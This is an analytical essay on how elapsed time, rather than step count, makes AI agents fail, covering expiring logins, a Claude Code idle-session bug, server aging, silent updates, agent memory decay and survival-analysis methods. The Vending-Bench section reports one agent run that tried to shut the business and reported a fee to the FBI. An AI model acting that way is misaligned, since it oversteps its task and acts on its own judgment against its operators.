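Logins and access tokens expire after a set time. The agent's next tool call then fails, and the agent may give up or lose unsaved work. Almost all of the hazard falls at one moment, such as minute 50, so a smooth curve fitted to elapsed time would describe it badly. Renewing the login restarts the timer. The tool usually returns an explicit error, which gives the agent a better chance of recovering than stale information does.

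Some expiry rules cause no error message. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes a fault in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the history, so the model can see why it made each edit. On March 26, Anthropic introduced a rule to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session idle for more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, leaving only the latest block of reasoning. Users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

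This is time-driven failure by the definition used here, since an idle hour made later steps worse without adding any. But the idle hour only triggered the fault, and each turn after it did further damage. The right measure is the longest idle gap rather than total elapsed time, because an agent that worked for eight hours without a long pause would never have triggered the fault. A fresh session would have cleared it.

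Anthropic needed over a week to confirm the cause, partly because the bug affected only stale sessions and two unrelated experiments hid it. Its evaluations did not reproduce the bug at first, and benchmarks that run agents without a break would also miss this kind of fault. The post is good evidence that elapsed time can cause failure in this way, but it gives no failure rates, so it can't show how often this happens.

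### Servers that age

Programs that run for a long time tend to deteriorate, for instance by gradually using up memory they never release. Engineers call this software aging, and they call the usual remedy, a planned restart, rejuvenation. Aging depends on workload as well as uptime, because a program that leaks memory with every request ages faster when it handles more requests.

*Characterizing Software Aging in GPU-Based LLM Serving Systems* (Cotroneo and Cukic, 2026) looked for aging in the servers that run language models. The study made six 36-hour runs, all with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Four runs used vLLM, a popular open-source serving program, with either its older engine (V0) or its newer one (V1). In two of those four, vLLM was hosted by Triton, NVIDIA's general-purpose server. The other two runs used a simple server written with PyTorch, a machine-learning library.

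| Server | Target requests per second | Growth in private memory per hour |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM V1 | 2.55 | 1.8 KB |
| vLLM V0 | 0.80 | 13 KB |
| Triton with vLLM V1 | 1.75 | 5.9 KB |
| Triton with vLLM V0 | 2.17 | 157 KB |
| PyTorch, overloaded | 0.17 | 31 KB |
| PyTorch, light load | 0.05 | 103 KB |

Every server leaked memory, but even the worst would lose only about 110 MB in 30 days. GPU memory showed no significant trend. Response times, throughput and the share of dropped requests stayed level, apart from a slowdown of about 2% over 36 hours on the vLLM V1 server, so users would have noticed almost nothing. A leak much larger than any of these could eventually crash a server or slow it until the agent's requests time out.

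The two PyTorch runs give some evidence on whether time or work drives the leak. If each request leaked a fixed amount, the lightly loaded server should have leaked about a third as much as the overloaded one. Instead, it leaked more than three times as much. Cotroneo and Cukic take this as a sign that elapsed time is the main driver. The result counts against a fixed leak per request, but a purely time-driven leak would have been the same at both loads. With one run per setup, the difference may be due to chance.

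Whether a shared server ages with requests or with time matters less for a single agent, because the server handles requests from many users and one agent's steps add little to its workload. Even if requests caused all the aging, the server would keep getting worse while the agent waited. Aging also builds up from the server's last restart, so a new agent can take its first step on a server that has been running for a month.

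### Silent updates

A provider can replace the model behind an agent, or change its settings, while a task is running. The new version may handle instructions differently or work less thoroughly, so the agent may fail at something it could do the day before. Going back to the earlier version removes this cause of failure, and pinning the version in advance avoids it.

Besides the bug with idle sessions, Anthropic's account described two faults of this kind, neither of which involved a change to the models' weights. On March 4, the company lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, and it reversed this on April 7 after users complained. On April 16, it added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

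The timing of an update doesn't depend on how long a run has been going, so updates affect a new run as much as an old one. But a long run is more likely to span an update. Anthropic made these three changes in about six weeks, or roughly one every two weeks. At that rate, if updates reach sessions already under way, a one-hour run has about a 1 in 340 chance of spanning a change, and a one-week run has about a 1 in 2 chance.

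The changes affected different users on different dates, and together they looked like a broad, uneven decline. An analyst who compared agents in February with agents in late March could easily have mistaken this for gradual deterioration.

### Memories that lose facts

Agents that work for weeks keep notes between sessions, and maintaining those notes can damage them even on a day when the agent does nothing. For example, a nightly job might summarize the notes and delete the originals. The agent fails later, when it needs a detail that the summary left out and that can be recovered only from a copy of the original notes.

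In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) built AgingBench, a benchmark that measures how agents' memories deteriorate. They tested ten memory systems and six models in about 400 runs of 50 to 200 sessions each. Each session is a synthetic conversation with facts planted in it, such as the user's favorite cosmetics brand. In the main experiments, all the plain facts appear in the first eight sessions, and the agent answers questions about them at ten checkpoints between sessions 8 and 50. A fixed rule compares each answer with the correct one. The benchmark distinguishes four mechanisms of deterioration.

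| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Measure at session 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | The memory drops details as it summarizes or rewrites its contents | Share of facts no longer in memory |
| Interference | Similar facts crowd out the right one | Fall in accuracy since session 8 on facts still in memory |
| Revision | The agent answers with an outdated value | Share of changed values answered with another version |
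| Maintenance | An operation on the agent, such as a change of model, removes stored knowledge | Extra share of stored facts lost, compared with a run without the operation |

Zhu and colleagues call the first two accumulation-driven, because they worsen as the memory fills up, and the other two event-driven.

No memory system did best on all four. With GPT-6 Luna, a system that stored every message and searched for relevant ones lost no facts, but its accuracy on them fell by 37 percentage points, and it gave an outdated version of 54% of the changed values. A system that condensed older sessions into a short summary gave outdated versions of only 4% of the changed values, but it lost 97% of the facts that never changed.

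Newer models helped most when they could read the whole history. Given all the past conversations, GPT-4o mini answered 8% of the fact questions correctly at session 50, GPT-6 Luna 94% and Claude Haiku 5.5 97%. With the search-based memory, where a model can use only the messages that the search finds, the same three models scored 58%, 62% and 69%.

To locate such failures, the researchers replaced parts of the memory with perfect substitutes, called oracles. They compared three conditions:

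- the system as it normally runs, with accuracy $A_1$;
- the system's own stored notes with perfect retrieval, with accuracy $A_2$;
- the relevant original messages, which bypass both storage and retrieval, with accuracy $A_3$.

The gap $A_2 - A_1$ estimates the errors due to retrieval, $A_3 - A_2$ estimates those due to writing, and $1 - A_3$ estimates those the model makes even when given the evidence. The oracles also supply the misleading facts, without marking them as misleading.

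In one example, the user's budget app works with ZephyrBank, while an acquaintance's app works with StarlingBank. Six of seven memory systems wrongly linked the user's app to StarlingBank. Perfect retrieval corrected three of them, but the other three needed the original messages because their notes no longer linked the user's app to ZephyrBank. With the original messages, GPT-6 Luna answered 97 to 98% of all questions correctly at session 50. The losses came from the memory systems, as one would expect if the model itself doesn't age.

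To test the effect of maintenance, Zhu and colleagues replaced the model that writes the memory at session 30, kept the model that reads it, and compared each run with a paired run without the change. Replacing GPT-6 Luna with GPT-4o mini in runs with a notebook memory increased the share of stored facts lost by session 50 by 18 percentage points. The reverse replacement reduced it by 21 points. Results varied a lot between histories, with standard deviations of 25 and 30 points. But in runs with a folded summary, replacing Claude Haiku 4.5 with the newer Haiku 5.5 increased the loss by 64 points. Replacing the model had little effect on search-based memories.

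AgingBench measures age in sessions. The conversations carry dates, but a real one-month pause between sessions 30 and 31 would leave every stored fact in place. Compression and interference therefore result largely from use, and are closer to step-driven than to time-driven failure. A session is not a fixed unit of age either, because the 50-session histories contain as much competing material as the researchers would normally spread over 200 sessions.

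Event-driven aging is closer to the effect of time, because people change their plans and companies replace models on dates that have little to do with how many steps an agent has taken. However, the benchmark also schedules these events at chosen sessions, and the user tells the agent about every changed value. In real use, some changes would go unannounced. The new model did its damage gradually as it later rewrote the notes, much as Claude Code's idle hour did harm only through the turns that followed. Zhu and colleagues do not establish whether these losses build up in the same way over weeks of real deployment.

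### Simulated days

Some benchmarks span months, but only in simulated time. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), agents run a vending machine business, starting with $500 and paying a $2 daily fee. Each tool call advances the simulated clock by 5 minutes to 5 hours, and a separate tool skips to the next day. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs took 5 to 10 real hours.

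On average, every model eventually stopped selling, Claude 3.5 Sonnet after 102 simulated days and o3-mini after 86. Backlund and Petersson tested whether a full context was to blame by comparing the day each model stopped selling with the day its 30,000-token memory filled up. The correlation across nine models was only 0.167, and they concluded that long input alone does not explain the decline. But with nine points, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about −0.56 to 0.75, so it is very weak evidence for their conclusion. Sonnet's record is better evidence, since it kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full.

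The daily fee is a purely time-driven hazard inside the simulation, because an agent that did nothing would run out of money after 250 days. Most of the observed failures had a different cause. An agent would receive an email with an expected delivery date, assume on that morning that the goods had arrived, and get an error when it tried to stock the machine. The delivery often came later the same day, so waiting a few more hours would often have solved the problem. Instead, the agents got sidetracked, and one Sonnet run tried to close the business and then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI.

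Agents get through simulated days at different rates, but this variation does not reliably separate the effects of time from those of steps, because the agents choose the rate themselves. o3-mini, for example, had long stretches in which it did little except skip to the next day, and its sales had already stopped by then. Such runs show many days per step and poor results, but the failure may have caused the waiting. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a later version that fixes the length at one simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers and failed deliveries. The first version instead fixed the number of messages and let the days vary. In both, the agent sets the pace. *MerchantBench*, with 48 runs of an online shop over 365 simulated days, uses the same kind of clock.

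Simulations like these can cheaply test how agents deal with delays, dates and changing conditions. They cannot expose an agent to a year of real server uptime, expiring logins or model updates unless the designers add those events. A simulator may also stop its clock while the model is answering, so that slow replies use up no simulated time, though Hu and Wang (2026) repeated their *LongBusBench* bus-control test with the clock running.

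### Which channels have been measured

The channels depend on the time elapsed since different moments, few of which coincide with the start of the agent's run. A log that records only the run's total elapsed time would not show most of these moments.

| Channel | When its clock starts | Evidence in agents |
|---|---|---|
| Stale information and timestamps | When the agent last checked | Measured for single decisions, with written rather than real gaps |
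| Expiring logins | When the login was issued | Plausible, with no measured failure rate |
| Idle-session rules | At the last activity | One documented fault, with no failure rate |
| Aging servers | At the last restart | Memory leaks measured in servers, with almost no effect on users in 36 hours |
| Silent updates | On the release date, for all runs at once | Documented, with a 3% drop on one evaluation |
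| Memory maintenance | At the last maintenance event | Measured in sessions, with no real waiting |

The evidence is strongest that models misjudge how old their information is, and that changes to an agent's memory or settings can make the agent perform worse. None of these studies measured how many more tasks failed when real hours passed but the agent's steps stayed the same.

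## Putting steps and time into one hazard model

The simplest way to put steps and elapsed time into one model is to give each its own risk and add the two. Let $a$ be the risk of failure per step, $b$ the risk per minute, and $r(t)$ the agent's pace in steps per minute. The hazard per minute is then

$$h(t) = a\,r(t) + b.$$

Failure is step-driven if $a > 0$ and time-driven if $b > 0$. None of the agent studies above measured both risks, so the values below are made up.

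### One pace, then two

Suppose every run works at one step a minute and the hazard is estimated at 0.012 per minute. The analyst can then infer only that $a + b = 0.012$. The risk might come entirely from steps, with $(a, b) = (0.012, 0)$, entirely from time, with $(a, b) = (0, 0.012)$, or from any split in between, because all of these predict the same survival curve.

Now suppose that otherwise similar runs work at three steps a minute and have a hazard of 0.020. That gives a second equation:

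$$a + b = 0.012, \qquad 3a + b = 0.020.$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $2a = 0.008$, so $a = 0.004$ and $b = 0.008$. The ratio $b/a$ converts minutes into steps of equal risk. Here it is 2, so one minute carries as much risk as two steps.

To get the survival function, add up the hazard from the start of the run. The pace adds up to the number of steps taken so far, $N(t)$, so

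$$S(t) = \exp\left\{-\int_0^t [a\,r(u) + b]\,du\right\} = \exp\{-(a\,N(t) + b\,t)\}.$$

The code-repair agent with 60 steps in an hour would survive 49% of the time. Doubling the steps within the same hour would lower survival to 38%, and instead adding an hour's freeze with no extra steps would lower it to 30%. Cutting the plan to 30 steps over the same hour would raise survival to 55%, and doing all 60 steps in half an hour would raise it to 62%. At this exchange rate, faster tests would help more than a shorter plan.

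Estimating the split takes many failures. If only time matters, the hazard per minute should be the same at both paces, and if only steps matter, it should be three times as high at the faster one. Suppose the analyst observes 1,000 minutes of running at each pace and sees 12 failures at the slower pace and 20 at the faster. The ratio is 1.67, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 3.4, which includes both extremes. With 120 and 200 failures in ten times as many minutes, the interval narrows to between 1.3 and 2.1, so both steps and time must matter. Even then, a minute could add as much risk as anywhere from 0.8 to 5 steps. The time risk $b$ is harder to estimate than the step risk, because it is the hazard at a pace of zero and the agents in these runs never stop taking steps.

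### Mileage, landings and the choice of clock

Reliability engineers have long had the same problem. A car ages in both months and miles, so warranties usually limit both. *Alternative time scales and failure time models* (Duchesne and Lawless, 2000) gives the example of aircraft, where age, flight hours and the number of landings may all matter. *Failure models indexed by two scales* (Singpurwalla and Wilson, 1998) links time and usage through an additive hazard, much like the one above, and applies it to setting warranties.

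Khaim Kordonsky, a specialist in aircraft fatigue at the Soviet airline Aeroflot, looked instead for a single clock made from a weighted sum of the others. Gertsbakh, in *Kh. B. Kordonsky*, a memoir of their work together, illustrates the idea with an imaginary device that ages in operating hours and in cycles. A quarter of the devices run five cycles an hour and fail after 1,000 hours, half run one cycle an hour and fail after 3,000 hours, and the rest run one cycle every five hours and fail after 5,000 hours. Failure times are widely scattered on either clock, but hours plus cycles equal 6,000 at every failure. An owner who tracks only hours and must prevent all failures has to replace every device just before hour 1,000. At $1,000 per replacement, that costs $1 per hour of operation. Replacing each device just before the combined clock reaches 6,000 costs about $0.47 per hour.

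Kordonsky and Gertsbakh defined the best clock as the one with the smallest coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the failure times divided by their mean. For the imaginary device, the coefficient is 0.47 in hours, 0.47 in cycles and zero on the combined clock. The rule works much less well for random failures. If half the agents in the two-pace example work at each pace and all run until they fail, the coefficient is 1.06 in minutes, 1.08 in steps and 1.00 on the correct combined clock. Most samples would be too small to show these differences reliably.

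*Multiple Time Scales in Survival Analysis* (Duchesne, 1999) found that the weights can be estimated precisely only if units differ a lot in how they accumulate usage and failures bunch closely together on the combined clock. In a simulation of 100 cars based on real warranty data, mileage carried nearly all the risk, and its true weight relative to age was 840. The estimate from one typical sample was about 30 million. Yet the fitted model's survival probabilities were within about two percentage points of the true ones at all six combinations of age and driving rate that Duchesne checked. A model can therefore predict failures well while giving almost no information about how much each clock contributes. An agent developer who only wants to know the chance of finishing a two-hour job at the usual pace may not need the relative weights.

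### When the totals are enough

Oakes (2026), in *On Multiple Time Scales and Collapsibility*, returns to a condition that Oakes introduced in 1995. A failure distribution is collapsible if the chance of having survived to a given point depends only on the totals on each clock at that point, and not on the route the unit took to get there. For an agent, this means

$$\Pr(T > t \mid \text{the whole history of steps}) = S(t, N(t)).$$

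The additive model with constant $a$ and $b$ meets the condition because its survival function depends only on $N(t)$ and $t$. Suppose one agent takes 60 steps in its first hour and then waits an hour, while another waits for the first hour and takes its 60 steps in the second. Under the model, both have a 30% chance of surviving the full two hours. At one hour, however, the first has a 49% chance of having survived, while the second, which has taken no steps, has a 62% chance.

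Duchesne points out that a single clock always exists, because the cumulative hazard, calculated from a unit's full history, works as one. It is more useful to ask whether a weighted sum of the totals is enough. If it is, the exchange rate is easy to explain. In Duchesne's example, if each pack of cigarettes ages a smoker by one day, a 50-year-old who has smoked 3,650 packs is as old as a 60-year-old who never smoked. Oakes also discusses smoking and cautions that such summaries are compelling but oversimplified, particularly as statements about what would have happened to one person. Likewise, an exchange rate of two steps per minute does not mean that an agent could safely take two more steps if someone cut a minute from its run, because the agent might have spent that minute on a test that would have caught a mistake.

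A test of whether a combined clock is enough needs runs that reach the same step count and elapsed time by different routes. Runs at different constant paces never do, because the faster run has always taken more steps by any given time. Duchesne notes that collapsibility holds trivially for such runs, so they cannot be used to test it.

Duchesne and Rosenthal (2003), in *On the Collapsibility of Lifetime Regression Models*, worked out which hazards are collapsible. Let the risk per step be $\alpha(t,n)$ and the risk per minute $\beta(t,n)$, where both may depend on the elapsed time $t$ and the number of steps so far $n$. For sudden failures with a hazard of $\alpha r + \beta$, the totals are enough only if

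$$\frac{\partial \alpha}{\partial t} = \frac{\partial \beta}{\partial n}.$$

For a combined clock to exist, an extra minute must raise the risk of a step by as much as an extra step raises the risk of a minute. This holds if the step risk depends only on the step count and the time risk only on elapsed time, because both increases are then zero. An agent whose steps become riskier as it takes more of them can therefore still have a combined clock. The condition is stricter if the hazard depends only on elapsed time and the current pace. The hazard must then be linear in pace, and the risk per step must stay constant throughout the run.

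Duchesne and Rosenthal's proof assumes that usage grows smoothly, which rules out counts such as landings or agent steps. They expect the results to hold when the count is large enough for a smooth curve to approximate it. That seems reasonable for 60 short steps, but not for an agent that makes four hour-long tool calls.

The condition also requires damage to be cumulative and permanent, but time can harm an agent in several ways that don't meet this requirement. Renewing a login removes the risk built up so far, and the idle-session bug in Claude Code depended on one long gap, so only one of two agents with the same totals might trigger it. In these cases, the model's clock should measure time since the relevant event, such as the last login or the last activity. *Statistical analysis of time-to-event data with multiple time scales (2026)*, a dissertation, describes time scales as proxies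 for the mechanisms that cause an event. A single $b$ for elapsed time combines several such mechanisms.

### Adding, multiplying and interacting

In a proportional model, pace multiplies the hazard instead of adding to it. Two common forms of this model fit the hazards of 0.012 and 0.020 exactly as well as the additive model does. The table shows what each predicts at other paces.

| Hazard per minute at pace $r$ | Frozen agent, $r = 0$ | $r = 2$ | $r = 6$ |
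|---|---|---|---|
| Additive: $0.004r + 0.008$ | 0.0080 | 0.0160 | 0.0320 |
| Proportional, exponential: $0.0093\,e^{0.255r}$ | 0.0093 | 0.0155 | 0.0430 |
| Proportional, power: $0.012\,r^{0.465}$ | 0 | 0.0166 | 0.0276 |

Between the two observed paces, the models are nearly impossible to tell apart. Their predictions differ most for a frozen agent, which is the case that matters for time-driven failure. An agent that is working normally when someone freezes it for an hour has a 62% chance of surviving the hour under the additive model, 57% under the exponential model, and 100% under the power model. The analyst's choice of formula alone can therefore rule out time-driven failure during a pause.

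Neither proportional model is collapsible, because the hazard isn't linear in pace in either one. Under the power model, an agent that takes 60 steps in the first hour and none in the second has a 49% chance of surviving both hours, compared with 35% if it spreads the 60 steps evenly.

In an interacting model, each clock changes the effect of the other. Information that goes stale is a natural example, since its age does no harm until the agent acts on it. One simple version lets the risk per step grow with elapsed time:

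$$h(t) = (a + c\,t)\,r(t) + b.$$

If $c = 0.0001$ and the other values stay the same, the agent that works for an hour and then waits has a 25% chance of surviving both hours. The agent that waits first has an 18% chance, because it takes all its steps when its information is older. If $b$ were zero, there would be no failures without steps, but runs at one step a minute would still show a hazard that rises with elapsed time. In this case, there is no single answer to what share of the failures is due to steps and what share is due to time.

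Many analysts use the Cox model, a proportional model that doesn't require a formula for how the hazard changes along the main clock. They still have to choose the clock. Chalise, Chicken and McGee (2015), in *Time Scales in Epidemiological Analysis*, estimated the effect of blood pressure on deaths from coronary heart disease in 54 groups totaling 236,624 people, once with time since joining the study as the clock and once with age. The two estimates differed significantly in 40 groups, and in five of them the age-based estimate made high blood pressure look protective. Most of the disagreement came from treating people as if they had been under observation since birth. When Chalise and colleagues counted each person only from the age of joining, the estimates differed significantly in just three groups. The same mistake is easy to make with agents on a shared server. If an agent starts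 work when the server has been up for a month, it was not at risk during that month, and the analysis should count it only from when it started.

Statisticians can also estimate the hazard as a smooth surface over both clocks, without assuming a formula for either. *TwoTimeScales* (Carollo, Eilers and colleagues, 2026) divides the plane formed by the two clocks into small cells, counts the deaths and the time at risk in each, and fits a surface with a penalty for abrupt changes. Its example follows 2,982 breast cancer patients by age and by time since surgery. Both clocks advance at the same speed, so every patient moves along a diagonal line, and the patients cover the plane only because they had surgery at different ages.

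This suits pairs such as an agent's running time and its server's uptime, but not steps and minutes, which advance at different speeds. A step and a minute that start from the same point can carry different risks, so a full description needs two surfaces, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, instead of one. It also needs runs spread across the plane of steps and minutes. If every agent works at about one step a minute, the data lie along one line and the smoothing penalty alone determines the rest of the surface. Carollo and colleagues advise caution about such extrapolation even in their simpler case.

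Clocks that run at the same speed have their own identification problem. *Non-Smooth Backfitting for Excess Risk Additive Regression Model with Two Survival Time-Scales* (Hiabu, Nielsen and Scheike, 2019) adds a hazard that depends on age to one that depends on time since a heart attack. Moving a constant from one hazard to the other leaves the total unchanged, so the paper has to fix the constant by convention. Similarly, no amount of data could show whether a constant risk per minute belongs to an agent's running time or to its server's uptime. Steps and minutes avoid this problem only when the number of steps per minute varies.

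### Why natural variation in pace is not enough

Agents work at different paces. In one task from *OSWorld-Human (2025)*, the agent S2 took 50 steps in a little over 40 minutes, while the agent GTA1 took 54 steps in almost twice that time. But a difference in their failure rates could come from any other difference between the two agents. Even for a single agent, the pace depends partly on the work. *Held While Waiting* (Sreenivasa, 2026) timed 3,549 steps of customer-service agents and found a median wait for the model of about 2.7 seconds. Each extra token in the model's answer added about 19 milliseconds, while input length had no measurable effect between 5,000 and 10,000 tokens. An agent that writes 500 extra tokens on a difficult step therefore waits almost ten seconds longer.

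The reliability models assume that nothing like this happens. Duchesne requires usage to be external, meaning that it is determined independently of the failure, and Duchesne and Rosenthal likewise assume that usage does not respond to wear. Mileage roughly meets this requirement, because most people don't drive more when their engine is about to break down. But an agent's pace can respond to the difficulty of the task and to trouble that has already begun.

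Hard tasks can slow agents down. A large code base may have both more obscure bugs and a slower test suite, so the agent takes fewer steps per minute and fails more often for reasons unrelated to elapsed time. An agent in trouble can also speed up, for instance when a tool rejects every call immediately and the agent keeps trying. The table shows how each pattern would distort the two-pace example. In the second row, the slow runs have harder tasks, which raise their hazard by half. In the third, runs already in trouble increase the number of failures at the fast pace by half.

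| Pattern | Hazard at 1 step a minute | Hazard at 3 steps a minute | Estimated $a$ | Estimated $b$ | Steps one minute seems to be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace unrelated to difficulty or trouble | 0.012 | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 2 |
| Hard tasks slow the agent | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.017 | 17 |
| Trouble speeds the agent up | 0.012 | 0.030 | 0.009 | 0.003 | 1/3 |

More generally, let $u$ be the extra hazard from difficulty or trouble. A straight line fitted to hazard against pace has a slope of

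$$a + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(u, r)}{\mathrm{Var}(r)}.$$

If the extra hazard goes with a slow pace, the covariance is negative, so $a$ comes out too low and $b$ too high. If it goes with a fast pace, $a$ comes out too high and $b$ usually too low. Agents in trouble may also slow down by writing long answers or waiting for tools to time out, which produces the same bias as hard tasks. Both patterns can occur in the same data, so the analyst may not know the direction of the error.

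Studies of coding agents provide evidence of this kind of confounding for the number of steps, though not for pace. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) reports that failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones, depending on the agent and benchmark. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compares 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 tasks. Failed runs tended to be longer than the same agent's successful runs, but shorter than other agents' successful runs on the same task. Hard tasks make runs both longer and more likely to fail, which can explain the first result. The second comparison controls for the task but not for the agent, and more capable agents may do more checking, so it does not show that extra steps prevent failure.

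Failure can also make runs longer. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents (2025)* reports that RepairAgent, a program that fixes bugs, averaged 40 iterations in failed runs and 22 in successful ones, because it is built to keep trying until it finds a fix or something stops it. Pace calculated over a whole run can therefore be misleading. Suppose an agent makes its fatal mistake at minute 10, after 10 steps, and then makes 90 quick attempts to recover over the next 15 minutes. Its average pace is four steps a minute, but it was working at one step a minute when it failed. Using the average would attribute the failure to a fast pace and make $a$ look larger. Duchesne warns that models of this kind go wrong when usage contains information about the later failure. Calculating pace only from the steps before the mistake avoids that error, though the agent may already have been struggling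 by then.

A better comparison would use the same agent on the same task many times. That removes differences in difficulty, but an agent that gets confused in one attempt may still write longer answers and slow down. Variation in server speed is more promising because the agent does not cause it. However, slow servers are often overloaded, and dropped requests could then make the slow runs fail more often. An experimenter can avoid both problems by setting the pace at random, provided that the method of slowing the agent does not itself cause errors. Recording the cause of each failure gives a different kind of evidence, since an expired login and a wrong calculation can leave different traces in the log even when every run has the same pace.

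## Separating causes with competing-risks models

If the log of each failed run records whether steps or elapsed time caused the failure, an analyst can estimate both risks even when every agent works at the same pace. Suppose agents run for a total of 10,000 minutes at one step a minute and 120 of them fail, 40 from a step-driven cause and 80 from a time-driven one. Dividing 40 by the 10,000 steps gives a risk of 0.004 per step, and dividing 80 by the 10,000 minutes gives 0.008 per minute. Without recorded causes, estimating these risks requires runs at two different paces. Statisticians call this a competing-risks model because the first cause to occur ends the run, so the analyst cannot observe when the others would have ended it.

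### Rates and shares

The cause-specific hazard is the rate of failing from one named cause among runs that have not yet failed from any cause. If $K$ is the cause of failure,

$$h_k(t) = \lim_{\Delta \to 0} \frac{\Pr(t \le T < t + \Delta,\ K = k \mid T \ge t)}{\Delta}.$$

The cause-specific hazards add up to the total hazard $h(t)$. In the example, the hazard from steps is $0.004r$, where $r$ is the number of steps per minute, and the hazard from time is 0.008.

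The cumulative incidence is the probability of having failed from cause $k$ by a given point, with the other causes also operating:

$$F_k(t) = \int_0^t h_k(u)\,S(u)\,du.$$

A run can fail from cause $k$ at time $u$ only if nothing has ended it before, so $S(u)$ is survival from all causes together. When the hazards are constant, the formula becomes

$$F_k(t) = \frac{h_k}{h}\left(1 - e^{-ht}\right).$$

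At one step a minute, the total hazard is 0.012 per minute and 51% of runs fail within an hour, 17% from steps and 34% from time. At three steps a minute, 42% fail from steps and 28% from time. Time-driven failures become rarer although their hazard is unchanged, because more runs fail from steps first. *A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models* (2026) gives the example of a hypothetical cancer therapy that could make cancer deaths rarer by raising the risk of cardiovascular death, without affecting the cancer.

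Analysts sometimes calculate a Kaplan–Meier curve for each cause and count failures from the other cause as censored. At one step a minute, that gives 21% for steps and 38% for time. These add up to 59%, but only 51% of runs fail. The Aalen–Johansen estimator avoids this error. For each cause, it multiplies the share of runs still going at each failure by the fraction of them that fail from that cause, then adds up the results.

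The Fine–Gray model uses a different rate, the subdistribution hazard:

$$\tilde{h}_k(t) = \frac{h_k(t)\,S(t)}{1 - F_k(t)}.$$

The denominator of the Fine-Gray hazard includes runs that have already failed from another cause, as if they could still fail from the cause being studied. Of 100 slow runs, 49 are still working at minute 60 and 17 have had a step-driven failure, so the model counts 66 as at risk of time-driven failure.

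| Time-driven failures | 1 step a minute | 3 steps a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Cause-specific hazard per minute | 0.0080 | 0.0080 |
| Cumulative incidence at minute 60 | 34% | 28% |
| Subdistribution hazard at minute 60 | 0.0059 | 0.0033 |

A Fine–Gray regression would therefore find that a faster pace lowers the hazard of time-driven failure. This helps forecast how many runs will end with an expired login, but a developer who read it as a causal effect would wrongly think that speeding up the agent had made logins safer. Statistical Horizons, a company that teaches statistics courses, argues that the Fine–Gray method is not valid for causal inference and recommends cause-specific hazards instead. Even for forecasts, fitting a separate Fine–Gray model to each cause can give probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Calculating cumulative incidences from the cause-specific hazards avoids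 this problem.

Cause-specific hazards don't guarantee a causal answer either. If hard tasks slow agents down, the comparison between fast and slow runs is biased, and labeling failures by cause doesn't reduce that bias.

### A clock for each cause

A step-driven hazard is easiest to describe by step number and a time-driven one by elapsed time. Medical statisticians face a similar problem with cancer patients, whose risk of dying from the cancer depends mainly on time since diagnosis, while their risk of dying from other causes depends mainly on age. *On the choice of time scales in competing risks predictions* (Lee, Gouskova and colleagues, 2016) models each cause on its own time scale, then combines the two models to get cumulative incidences. In simulations, this predicted better than using a single time scale that was wrong for one of the causes. *A New Personalized Oral Cancer Survival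 Calculator to Estimate Risk of Death* uses the same approach in a calculator for patients.

For an agent, let $\alpha_j$ be the risk at step $j$, $\beta(u)$ the risk per minute at elapsed time $u$, and $N(t)$ the number of steps taken by time $t$. If the two risks combine without interacting, survival is

$$S(t) = \prod_{j=1}^{N(t)} (1 - \alpha_j)\; \exp\left\{-\int_0^t \beta(u)\,du\right\}.$$

The cumulative incidence of time-driven failure is the integral of $\beta(u)S(u)$. The step-driven incidence is the sum over all steps of $\alpha_j$ times the probability of surviving until just before step $j$.

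This is harder for agents than for patients, whose two clocks advance together. For an agent, the analyst needs to know when each step happened and, to make a forecast, must also predict how quickly the agent will take future steps.

Using the wrong time scale can create effects that do not exist. *The choice of time scales in survival analysis has implications* analyzed hospital data and found an apparent harm that arose only because using calendar time instead of time since admission changed which patients were compared. Calendar time also matters for agents, because providers can update models without notice.

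An analyst can also let the hazard of each cause depend on both clocks by fitting a separate smooth surface for each cause. *Competing risks models with two time scales* (Carollo, Putter and colleagues, 2025) does this for deaths from breast cancer and from all other causes among women diagnosed at age 50 or older. These surfaces can show whether a risk that seems to depend on one clock also varies with the other.

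The TwoTimeScales software, which Carollo and colleagues wrote for these models, requires the time each subject left observation and the event that occurred, if any. It assumes that a subject's two clocks differ by a fixed amount, which is not true of steps and minutes. Its fitting function also accepts ready-made tables of events and exposure, so an analyst could in principle build these from agent logs, with cells defined by step count and elapsed time. The exposure in each cell would be the number of steps for step-driven failures and the number of minutes for time-driven ones. The analyst would still have to calculate the cumulative incidences separately, along each run's own path.

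All these methods need a step index and a timestamp for every step, a cause label for every failure, and a record of how the other runs ended. Published evaluations rarely provide all of this. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, audited 102 evaluations of whether agents exceed their permissions, take forbidden shortcuts or stop when they should. The evaluations counted attempts in 17 different units, from a tool call to a wall-clock minute, and only 26 released any of their step-by-step records.

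### Labels that name symptoms

The weak point of this approach is its labels, which usually describe what went wrong, not whether steps or time caused it. *WORLDBENCH* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,600 office tasks, such as updating a spreadsheet and emailing a colleague about it. Every failed run got one of five labels: wrong output, collateral edit (an unwanted change to another file), iteration-cap hit, malformed loop or execution error. Wrong output was the most common label for the stronger models.

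A wrong total in a spreadsheet might come from an arithmetic error at step 12, which is step-driven, or from a price list that a colleague updated while the agent was waiting, which is time-driven. WorldBench gives each run a fresh copy of its files, so nobody else changes them, but in an office the same "wrong total" label would cover both cases. To tell them apart, the log would need to record which version of the price list the agent read and which was current when it wrote the total. The annotator has to judge whether the same steps would have failed without the delay.

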